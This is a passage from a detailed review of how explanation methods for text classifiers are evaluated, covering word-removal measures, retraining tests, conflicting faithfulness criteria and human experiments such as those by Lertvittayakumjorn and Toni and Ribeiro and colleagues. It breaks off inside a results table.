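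When the selected words appeared at the end of the text instead of being marked within it, span pairs won only two of the six comparisons with BERT, though they still won all six with BART. The simulator also received explanations for the test texts. Highlighting can leak the predicted class, although Sun and colleagues argue that these explanations cannot give away the answer because they contain only what is in the text. The comparison is with no explanation, and the tables include no results for random highlights.

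Complexity measures how far the attributions concentrate on a few items. With $P_i$ for item i's share of the total attribution, it is the entropy

$$-\sum_i P_i\ln P_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one item receives everything and $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ if ten items receive equal shares. Sun and colleagues take lower values as a sign that an explanation is easier to understand. Entropy seems a weak measure of this, because it counts a pair of long phrases as one item, the same as a single word.

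### Texts unlike anything in the training data

All these removal tests take a classifier trained on complete texts and give it a remnant such as "was the and for its". If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strange input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examined this out-of-distribution problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, summarise a further argument from this literature, that a network's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on the random values it had before training, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect.

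Removing words can leave unnatural text, which can distort both comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. If any removal lowers the classifier's confidence, even irrelevant words get high comprehensiveness scores. Atanasova and colleagues cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which models instead stayed confident after losing most of their input, although the few words left could look nonsensical to people. Those words would get excellent sufficiency scores.

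Comparison with random removal of the same number of words solves part of the problem, because it controls for the length of the remaining text, but it doesn't control for how unnatural the text becomes. A method that selects whole phrases may leave other phrases intact, while random deletion damages nearly all of them.

Like Shapley values and integrated gradients, the score also depends on what replaces the missing words. BERT was pretrained on text with many mask tokens, so masked text probably differs less from its training data than from that of an LSTM or a CNN.

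Picard and colleagues studied this choice with image classifiers. Using over 2,000 images, they ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how fast the class score fell as they replaced the most important pixels. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether they replaced the pixels with noise, a constant colour or a local average.

They proved that this can happen even in a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second feature seems more important. Adding noise changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first feature seems more important. Accordingly, the product of gradient and input is optimal when features are set to zero,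 and the plain gradient is optimal when noise is added.

Picard and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which resembles sufficiency. They started with an image made only of replacement pixels and restored the important original pixels first. The ranking was much more stable, but about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the network's training images, so methods did well if they quickly made the image look normal again. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images closer to the training images.

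The same asymmetry should affect texts when the selection is small. Keeping the top 1% of an 835-token review leaves eight tokens, whereas deleting them leaves 827. For short selections, unfamiliar input should therefore distort sufficiency more than comprehensiveness.

### Retraining after removal

One reply is to make the damaged texts familiar. ROAR (remove and retrain), a method by Hooker and colleagues for image classifiers, removes the most important features and trains a new model. For texts it would work like this:

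1. Train a classifier and explain its predictions on all training and test texts.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-ranked words from every text.
3. Train a new classifier of the same kind on the shortened texts.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random removal of the same share.

If accuracy falls further than after random removal, the selected words must have contained information about the class that the rest of the text could not replace. Unfamiliar input cannot explain the difference, because each classifier was trained on the same kind of damaged text that it has to classify. DeYoung and colleagues note that their measures resemble ROAR but use the existing model throughout.

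Retraining makes the problem of redundant evidence worse. Suppose positive reviews usually contain both "excellent" and "superb", and the original classifier relies on "excellent". A faithful explanation ranks that word first. A classifier retrained without it learns to use "superb" instead, so accuracy hardly changes. The explanation then scores no better than a random ranking, even though it correctly identified the word the original classifier relied on.

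A recursive version of ROAR by Madsen and colleagues addresses this by computing new explanations after each round of training. Once the new classifier relies on "superb", a faithful method ranks that word first, the next round removes it, and accuracy should then fall. The original version keeps using the first classifier's ranking, in which "superb" may be far down the list.

Both versions need a lot of computation. For example, ten removal steps with five random seeds and six explanation methods require training 300 classifiers, plus more for random removal. The recursive version also requires new explanations of the training texts at every step.

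A more basic objection is that the retrained classifiers are different models from the one being explained. Suppose a method highlights words that are informative about the class but that the original classifier ignores. The retrained classifiers could have used those words, so removing them lowers accuracy and the method scores well, even though it misdescribed the original classifier. Retraining is therefore better suited to finding where a dataset contains information about the class than to explaining why a classifier made a particular prediction.

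### Testing the measures themselves

With so many measures available, researchers have begun to test the measures themselves. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared measures by how often they prefer a faithful explanation to a random one. One can write this as the probability

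$$\Pr\left[\,m(e_{\text{faithful}})\ \text{is better than}\ m(e_{\text{random}})\,\right]$$

for a measure m. A measure that assigns scores by chance would prefer the faithful explanation half of the time, if there are no ties.

Suppose the review with "excellent" and "superb" has 20 different words, "excellent" is the faithful explanation, and the random word is drawn from the other 19. On sufficiency, "excellent" beats 18 of the 19 words and ties with "superb". On comprehensiveness, it ties with all 19. If two words are selected instead, "excellent" and "superb" together beat every other pair on comprehensiveness, but on sufficiency they tie with any pair that contains one of them. So a measure's success in this test depends on how many words are selected and how much redundant evidence the texts contain.

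The test needs explanations already known to be more faithful than random ones. Planted words could provide them. Otherwise, the researcher has to assume that established methods beat chance on average, which is what the removal tests are meant to check. Also, a measure that always scores a good explanation above random words may still fail to rank two good explanations correctly.

The measures may also disagree because they measure different things. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image explanations and concluded that these measures capture different notions of faithfulness. If so, testing each measure's reliability does not settle which one to use.

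### When each explanation wins once

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which three common criteria rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they used infidelity, which checks whether attributions predict the effects of changes to the input. If the changes are deletions of one word at a time from a text of n words, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\phi_i-\left[p(x)-p(x_{\setminus i})\right]\right)^2$$

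where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word i. Lower is better.

The example has four features, which can be read as the words of a short text. The classifier's output, rescaled to a probability, is 1.00 for the full text. Deleting a single word lowers this by 0.60 for the first word, 0.15 for the second, 0.10 for the third and 0.05 for the fourth. The words interact strongly. The first two alone get a probability of only 0.05, the middle two 0.35, the last two 0.30, and the first and fourth 0.25. The example compares three explanations, and the removal measures use the two highest-ranked words from each.

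| Attributions of words 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one word, but its top two words are the worst choice on both removal measures.

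Such reversals also occur in the ERASER results, not just with an invented classifier. On five of the seven datasets, attention had better sufficiency than gradients but worse comprehensiveness, so which method ranked higher depended on the measure.

To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write each criterion as a combination of three choices:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

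The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered texts to compare with the original, $\ell$ determines which model responses count as favourable, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging them. Eight published criteria have been rewritten in this form. Comprehensiveness, for example, compares the text with one version without the selected words, and counts a fall in probability as favourable.

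Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, measure the same quantity with different errors, or share a concept that leaves important details open. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the last. A list of selected words could mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough for it. Researchers can judge the list's accuracy only after settling which meaning is intended, and that depends on what people use the list for.

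The conclusion is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which clearly test different claims. It is less clear that all eight criteria share one concept, because the framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes retraining tests such as ROAR and any view that a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their claim to what the framework covers.

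Their main case is the legal requirement that lenders in the United States give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, computed relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified is justified, because a rejection notice is meant to show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for this choice, but their illustration used a more favourable profile.

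The setting gives less guidance on interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

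Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, as happened with "excellent" and "superb", so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that covers both cases. They leave users of the Shapley ranking to explain why dividing up a joint effect should decide which reasons the applicant is told.

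## Choosing the better of two classifiers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether explanations are useful to people, which deleting words and recording probabilities cannot show. In three tasks, participants chose the better of two classifiers, guessed the predicted class from the selected words, and decided cases about which the classifier was unsure.

### The shared design

All three tasks use the same data, explanation methods and scoring. One dataset consists of Amazon reviews, each positive or negative. The other consists of abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, in computer science, mathematics or physics. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left out abstracts that belonged to more than one of these fields. They trained their convolutional network on 100,000 reviews and, separately, on 6,000 abstracts, and it reached macro-averaged F1 scores of 0.90 for reviews and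 0.94 for abstracts. They consider the abstracts easier to classify because a single keyword is often enough, whereas many reviews mention both good and bad points.

For each task and dataset, they chose 100 texts, half of them misclassified. They explained every prediction with all nine methods, using up to three fragments of evidence each time, which made 5,400 questions. Three crowd workers answered each question about a review. The abstracts require some knowledge of the subject, so graduates and postgraduate students in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering answered those questions, one person per question. The 367 participants for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts gave about 22 answers each on average.

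A classifier with an F1 score of 0.90 gets roughly one text in ten wrong, so misclassified texts count about five times as much in this study as they would in ordinary use. The average over all 100 texts is therefore a poor estimate of how a method would perform on a typical sample, and the separate averages for correct and incorrect predictions are more informative.

A right answer earns 1 point if the participant is confident and 0.5 if not. Wrong answers lose the same amounts, and "no preference", where the task allows it, scores 0. Suppose one worker confidently gives the right answer, a second gives it without confidence, and a third is confident but wrong. The question then scores

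$$\frac{1+0.5-1}{3}\approx 0.17$$

These scores depend on both accuracy and confidence. If a proportion q of the answers is right, the average is 2q − 1 when everyone is confident and q − 0.5 when no one is. An average of 0.24 can therefore mean that 62% of the answers were right and everyone was confident, or that 74% were right and no one was.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested each method against the best one in the same column of results, not against random fragments. Three tasks, two datasets and three groups of texts (all, correct, incorrect) give 18 columns with eight comparisons each, or 144 tests. If all nine methods were equally good, testing at the 0.05 level they used would still produce about seven significant results, and probably more, because the "best" method in each column would be whichever happened to score highest.

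### Two ways to make a classifier worse

The first task is meant for people who must judge a classifier by its explanations because they have no labelled texts to measure its accuracy. It requires a second, worse classifier for each dataset, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni produced the two in different ways.

The better review classifier trained for eight epochs, or passes through the training data, before its error on the validation texts levelled off. The worse one trained for a single epoch and had an F1 score of 0.81. The worse abstract classifier had the same number of training examples as the better one, but those for each class came from one narrow subtopic: computation and language for computer science, dynamical systems for mathematics, and quantum physics for physics. Its F1 score was 0.85 on abstracts from the full range of topics.

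The gap between the better and the worse classifier is nine points in both cases, but the faults are different. A network trained for one epoch may have learned roughly the right words but weight them poorly. A network trained only on quantum physics may have learned words that are poor indicators of physics in general. A list of selected words should reveal the second fault more easily, because that fault lies in which words the network uses.

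Participants saw the text, the predicted class, and each classifier's three strongest pieces of evidence highlighted in the text. They had to say which classifier was more reasonable. Both classifiers had predicted the same class, so participants could judge only by the highlights.

As long as the better classifier appears equally often in either position, the random baselines have an expected score of 0, and any other result is noise. Random fragments do not depend on the classifier, so they cannot help people identify the better one, however people react to them.

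### What people could tell from the highlights

These are the average scores for the first task:

| Method | Reviews, all | Both right | Both wrong | Abstracts, all | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
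| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On reviews, none of the methods helped. Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score, 0.07, compared with 0.02 for both random baselines, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no significant difference. The highest of seven scores would probably have been similar even if every method were useless. If one worker's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and workers answer independently, the standard error with 300 answers per method is about 0.04, and the best of seven methods with a true score of zero should score about 0.05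 on average.

The workers also hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, is

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the proportion of pairs of answers that agree and $P_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa was 0.054 for the choices alone and 0.050 with the confidence levels included. If chance agreement were 40%, for example, a kappa of 0.05 would mean that 43% of the pairs agreed. This rules out one possible reason for an average near zero, namely that the highlights clearly favoured the better classifier on half of the texts and clearly favoured the worse one on the other half. In that case, the workers would have agreed on each text.

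The abstracts gave a better result only when both classifiers were right. In those cases, the n-gram versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22, while random words scored −0.05 and random n-grams −0.16. The difference of 0.40 between LRP and random n-grams overstates the benefit, because the true score of random n-grams should be 0. An average over 50 texts has a standard error of up to 0.14, so the −0.16 could be due to chance. At that maximum, LRP's 0.24 is less than two standard errors above zero, and it is also the highest of seven scores.

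DeepLIFT's score makes chance a less likely explanation. The two methods return similar lists for this network, and participants judged them in separate questions, so the second test nearly repeats the first. LRP and DeepLIFT probably helped people somewhat on these texts. Single words from the same attributions scored lower, at −0.01 for LRP and 0.13 for DeepLIFT.

When both classifiers were wrong about an abstract, no method scored above 0.03. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that the evidence for a wrong prediction is usually unconvincing, even from a good classifier, unless the prediction has high confidence.

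The scoring is also a problem, because the better classifier is defined as the one with the higher F1 score over the whole test set, but participants judge one text at a time. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.81 is right about most reviews, often presumably for good reasons, and on a particular review it may have relied on better words than the classifier with the higher score. A faithful explanation would then lead people to choose the "wrong" classifier and lose points. Faithful explanations therefore cannot be expected to get a perfect score in this task, and we don't know how high they could score.

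A high score doesn't prove that a method is faithful, either. If a method's word lists happened to look worse whenever a network was poorly trained, people would pick the better classifier even though the lists named the wrong words.

### More fragments and broken phrases

Participants were also swayed by things that had little to do with the classifiers. When two explanations were about equally sensible, they preferred the one with more fragments, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note agrees with earlier psychological findings by Zemla and colleagues. They think this preference may explain the decision trees' poor scores. The tree for the better classifier usually concentrated on a few highly relevant fragments, and people took its shorter list as a sign of a less reasonable classifier. On abstracts that both classifiers got right, the decision trees scored −0.22, the lowest value in the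 table.

Some participants marked down fragments with awkward boundaries, such as one that ran from the end of a sentence about a "greedy algorithm" into the start of the next, "In this paper, we". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that practical systems should respect syntax when they select fragments.

Such preferences bias the result only when the feature people prefer is correlated with the quality of the classifier, as the number of fragments apparently was for the decision trees. Both explanations in a question come from the same method, so if broken phrases are equally common for the better and the worse classifier, they only add noise. A simple remedy is to show the same number of fragments for both classifiers, although this would hide a real difference if one does rely on fewer phrases.

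### How people read highlighted words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) examined such influences in a controlled experiment, reported in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with every word coloured a random shade of red and darker shades standing for greater importance. For one word per sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The colours already gave the answer, so nothing else about the word should have affected the rating. Because the shades were random, no property of a word was systematically linked to its colour.

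From the 7,500 ratings, Schuff and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor with a statistical model that allowed for differences between workers and between sentences. They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, then with new English sentences and real attributions from integrated gradients. This table shows which factors significantly affected the ratings:

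| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place in the series of sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Frequency of the word | No | No | Yes |
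| Position, capitals, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

In the first study, the depth of colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They gave lower ratings in longer sentences. Their ratings also rose as the session went on, and had not levelled off after 150 sentences.

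The effect of sentiment is the most relevant one for choosing a classifier. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than nearly neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues infer that people partly rated how much a word would matter to themselves, which is easier than judging how much it affected the model. Some comments support this. For example, one worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why punctuation would be important. An explanation should reveal that a classifier relies on full stops, because this is a fault, but this worker played it down.

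*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the analysis with longer texts from Wikipedia, using both random colours and SHAP values. It again found effects of word length, place in the series, capitals and grammatical role. People's interpretation of a highlighted word also depended on the words next to it.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants compared whole explanations instead of rating single words, so these effects may have been weaker or stronger in their study. Schuff and colleagues eliminated the influence of word length by replacing the coloured background with bar charts, and reduced the drift over the session by adjusting the colours to compensate for expected misreadings.

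### The original LIME experiment

Three years before Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, people had done much better at a similar choice. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two support vector machines, a type of classifier that was common before neural networks became dominant, on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One was their classifier that had relied on words from message headers. They trained the other after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

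The original classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts, at 94.0% compared with 88.6% for the cleaned one. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, where header words were no help. The cleaned classifier was right on 69.0% of these pages and the original on 57.3%, so anyone who went by newsgroup accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

Crowd workers without training in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six posts with up to six words each, and said which would do better in the real world. With LIME and carefully selected posts, 89% chose the cleaned classifier. To select the posts, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a large set of them and gave each word j an overall importance $I_j$, based on its attributions $W_{ij}$ in all posts i. They then looked for a small set of posts V with the greatest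 coverage:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|},\qquad c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i\in V:\ |W_{ij}|>0\right] I_j$$

Each word counts once toward coverage, however many of the selected posts it helps to explain. The procedure starts with no posts and repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage most, so it avoids showing the same few words six times. People chose the better classifier much more often with these posts than with randomly selected ones.

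The experiment also compared LIME with a method that removed words one by one, always taking the one that contributed most, until the prediction changed. People who saw this method's explanations were also good at choosing the cleaned classifier, but those who saw LIME's were better. The experiment had no random-word baseline, but as in the 2019 task, random words could not have favoured either classifier.

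In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's task, LIME scored −0.02 on reviews and 0.03 on abstracts, no better than guessing. One difference is that their participants judged one text at a time, whereas a person who sees six posts can combine the evidence. A score of 0.03 corresponds to at most 53% correct answers if everyone states a preference. If people judged six independent texts with 53% accuracy and chose the majority answer, tossing a coin after a tie, they would be right about 56% of the time. If LIME's score is accurate, seeing more texts therefore leaves most of the gap unexplained, but the score is uncertain enough that the true effect could be larger.

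The kind of fault probably matters more. People can see that "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with atheism without knowing anything about machine learning. But a review classifier whose training stopped too early may still highlight "great" and "broken", so people would notice nothing odd.

Ribeiro and colleagues had first tested classifier choice with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data and by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated users distrusted every artificial feature they saw, counted how many predictions depended on these features, and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. LIME consistently led to better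 choices than removing words one by one. But these users recognised every bad feature they saw, which real people can do only if the feature looks out of place.

### When both models look sensible

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) makes a related criticism, that the 2016 and 2019 experiments each relied on a single, easy comparison. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logically sound. If one classifier agrees with common sense and the other obviously does not, people can choose by their prior beliefs, almost regardless of the quality of the explanation.

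This describes the newsgroup experiment well. It fits the later study less well, since the worse classifiers there still had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.85, and people mostly failed to pick them out. But the proposal to vary the difficulty of the comparison is sound, and González and colleagues tried it on models that answer questions about a short passage from Wikipedia. They used three models:

- a good one, based on BERT;
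- a middling one, based on a smaller version of BERT, with an F1 score about 20 points lower;
- a very poor one, BERT trained to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs.

Participants saw the ten words with the highest attributions from each of two models and chose the one they expected to perform better. There were 120 questions, 48 participants and 1,440 answers in all. These are the proportions of right choices, where guessing would give 0.50:

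| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good and very poor model | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Good and middling model | 0.85 | 0.52 |

When the alternative was the very poor model, both explanation methods helped identify the better classifier, and the difference between them was not significant. When the alternative was the middling model, integrated gradients were no better than guessing, while plain gradients worked almost as well as before. A study with only the first comparison would have slightly favoured integrated gradients.

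Participants also had to describe how the worse model would fail. When they saw integrated gradients for the middling model, they complained in about half of their answers that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients may still have been the more faithful method, and that engineers might have used them better than crowd workers did. Their result therefore concerns what lay people can do with the highlights. It comes from question answering, where the highlights can contain the answer, so the figures may not apply to text classification.

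The middling model's 20-point deficit is more than twice the nine-point gaps in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study. If people can miss a 20-point difference, it is less surprising that they miss a nine-point one, although the two kinds of task are too different for a strict comparison.

### Finding the fault

Developers usually want to know what is wrong with a classifier, as well as which of two is better. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find such faults, using the uncleaned newsgroup classifier. Ten crowd workers each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per post, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers removed the marked words and trained a new classifier for each worker. Five new workers reviewed each of these classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250.

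Average accuracy on the web pages rose, even though none of the workers knew these pages existed. Each worker needed 3.6 minutes per round on average, so the three rounds that produced each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. When the posts came from the selection procedure, workers removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers had marked 174 of them. This agreement is high compared with the kappa of 0.05 for the review classifiers, and suggests that people readily agree on whether a single word belongs in a classifier, even when they cannot say which of two whole explanations is more reasonable.

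The study has no control group in which workers marked words for removal from a list made without explanations, such as the most frequent words in the training data. Such a list might also contain "Posting" and "Host", and the workers would presumably have removed them. So the experiment shows that people can repair a classifier with LIME, but not how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

In a smaller experiment with images, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They asked 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning to judge it, first from ten predictions alone and then with explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. Because everyone saw the explanations second,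 some of the change may come from seeing the same pictures twice.

Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn continued in this direction after the 2019 study. His 2021 thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, includes a framework in which people use explanations to find and correct faults in simple neural text classifiers. HILDIF, which he developed with colleagues, uses influence functions instead of highlighted words. These functions estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. The team tested HILDIF on BERT models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and report that human feedback made the models less dependent on accidental patterns in the training data. Unlike a list of words from the current text, this kind of explanation points to the training examples from which a model learned a bad rule.

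*Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) cites Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study as evidence that human experiments can test whether explanations expose a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations. The design can do this in principle, but the study did not establish which wrong words its two worse classifiers relied on. One was undertrained, and the other had learned from narrow subtopics. When people failed to notice a difference, the explanations might not have shown the suspicious words, the people might have overlooked them, or there might have been none.

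A researcher could separate these possibilities by planting a shortcut. They could train one review classifier on ordinary data and another on data in which, for example, the name of a particular shop nearly always accompanies a negative label. They would first check automatically whether each explanation method ranks the name highly. People would then compare the two classifiers, some using the explanations and others using random words. If the explanation listed the name and people still preferred the second classifier, the problem would be how they read the explanation. A shop's name would also be a harder test than "Posting", because a reader can easily imagine why it might belong in a negative review.

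## Guessing the predicted class from the selected words

In the second task, participants tried to guess which class a single classifier had predicted for a text. They saw up to three fragments of evidence from the text, but not the full text, and chose its most likely class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the better network for each dataset, and only texts for which it gave the predicted class a probability above 90%, because explanations are often unclear when the network is undecided or the text is ambiguous. The scoring was the same as in the first task.

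The right answer was the network's prediction, even if it was wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni justify this by arguing that a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction helps developers understand a weakness and create training examples to correct it. These are the average scores:

| Method | Reviews, all | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Abstracts, all | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
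|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random n-grams | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP, n-grams | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.23 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
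| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

If everyone had answered confidently, LIME's 0.70 would mean that 85% of the answers were right. On reviews, LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees did not differ significantly. On abstracts, LIME was significantly better than every other method overall and on wrong predictions, but on correct predictions it was not significantly better than Grad-CAM-Text or the trees. The crowd workers also agreed with one another much more than when they compared two classifiers (Fleiss' kappa was 0.37, up from 0.05).

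### Evidence for the predicted class or for the true one

The misclassified texts test whether a method's evidence is class-discriminative. A negative review that the network classifies as positive usually contains both positive and negative words, and a class-discriminative method should select the positive ones. LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the trees did this well on reviews. LRP and DeepLIFT produced acceptable evidence only when the prediction was right.

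With two classes, the scores for right and wrong predictions, $s_r$ and $s_w$, can be separated into two tendencies:

$$\text{towards the predicted class}=\frac{s_r+s_w}{2},\qquad \text{towards the true class}=\frac{s_r-s_w}{2}$$

For LIME on reviews, these values are 0.69 and 0.05. For DeepLIFT's n-grams they are 0.23 and 0.24, so people could infer the review's real sentiment from the fragments about as well as they could infer the network's decision. The calculation assumes that the misclassified reviews were otherwise no harder to judge than the correctly classified ones.

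One possible cause is that LRP and DeepLIFT explain only the predicted class's score and ignore a word's effect on the other classes. But Grad-CAM-Text does the same and still did well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

LRP had done much better on Poerner and colleagues' hybrid documents. But in that test, even the word "are" counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence, although people can't guess a sentiment from it. A method can therefore be class-discriminative in an automatic test and still select words that don't help people guess the predicted class.

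### Random phrases from abstracts

On abstracts, random n-grams scored slightly higher than the single words selected by LRP and DeepLIFT, probably because the n-grams contain about three times as much text. Abstracts have technical terms throughout, so a few random phrases often reveal the field.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that LRP and DeepLIFT should show the most relevant words with their context. The n-gram versions did score higher on both datasets, but so did random n-grams. Subtracting the score of the matching random baseline gives a different picture:

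| Method | Reviews, words | Reviews, n-grams | Abstracts, words | Abstracts, n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

In three of the four comparisons, the advantage over random selection was smaller with n-grams than with single words. The added context helped readers, but randomly selected n-grams would have given them most of the same help. Single words can be enough, since those selected by LIME beat random words by 0.63 on both datasets.

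The study does not establish that random n-grams are better than LRP's or DeepLIFT's words. Its significance tests compared each of the three only with LIME, and a difference of 0.03 is far too small to be reliable with 100 answers per method. If individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.8, a true difference of 0.03 would equal two standard errors only with about 5,700 texts per method.

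Random n-grams also scored 0.25 on misclassified abstracts, so people shown random phrases tended to choose the same wrong class as the network. Many of these abstracts presumably read like papers from another field, as a physics paper full of theorems might. For such texts, a shared wrong answer is weak evidence that an explanation method has found what caused the network's error.

### Highlights within the full text

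A year earlier, *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) had people guess a classifier's output with the whole text in view. The texts were film reviews, either positive or negative, and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. A simple neural network classified the reviews with 83% accuracy and the posts with 94%. Crowd workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and the instructions warned them that the classifier could be wrong. Five workers judged each explanation, giving 8,100 answers on reviews and 7,200 on posts.

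Besides random words and LIME with 500 or 5,000 samples, Nguyen tested two other methods. One deletes each word in turn and records the fall in the predicted class's probability. The other uses the gradient, including its sign. These are the percentages of right guesses with ten highlighted words, averaged over the two classes:

| Method | Reviews, prediction right | Reviews, prediction wrong | Posts, prediction right | Posts, prediction wrong |
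|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 57 | 47 | 66 | 51 |
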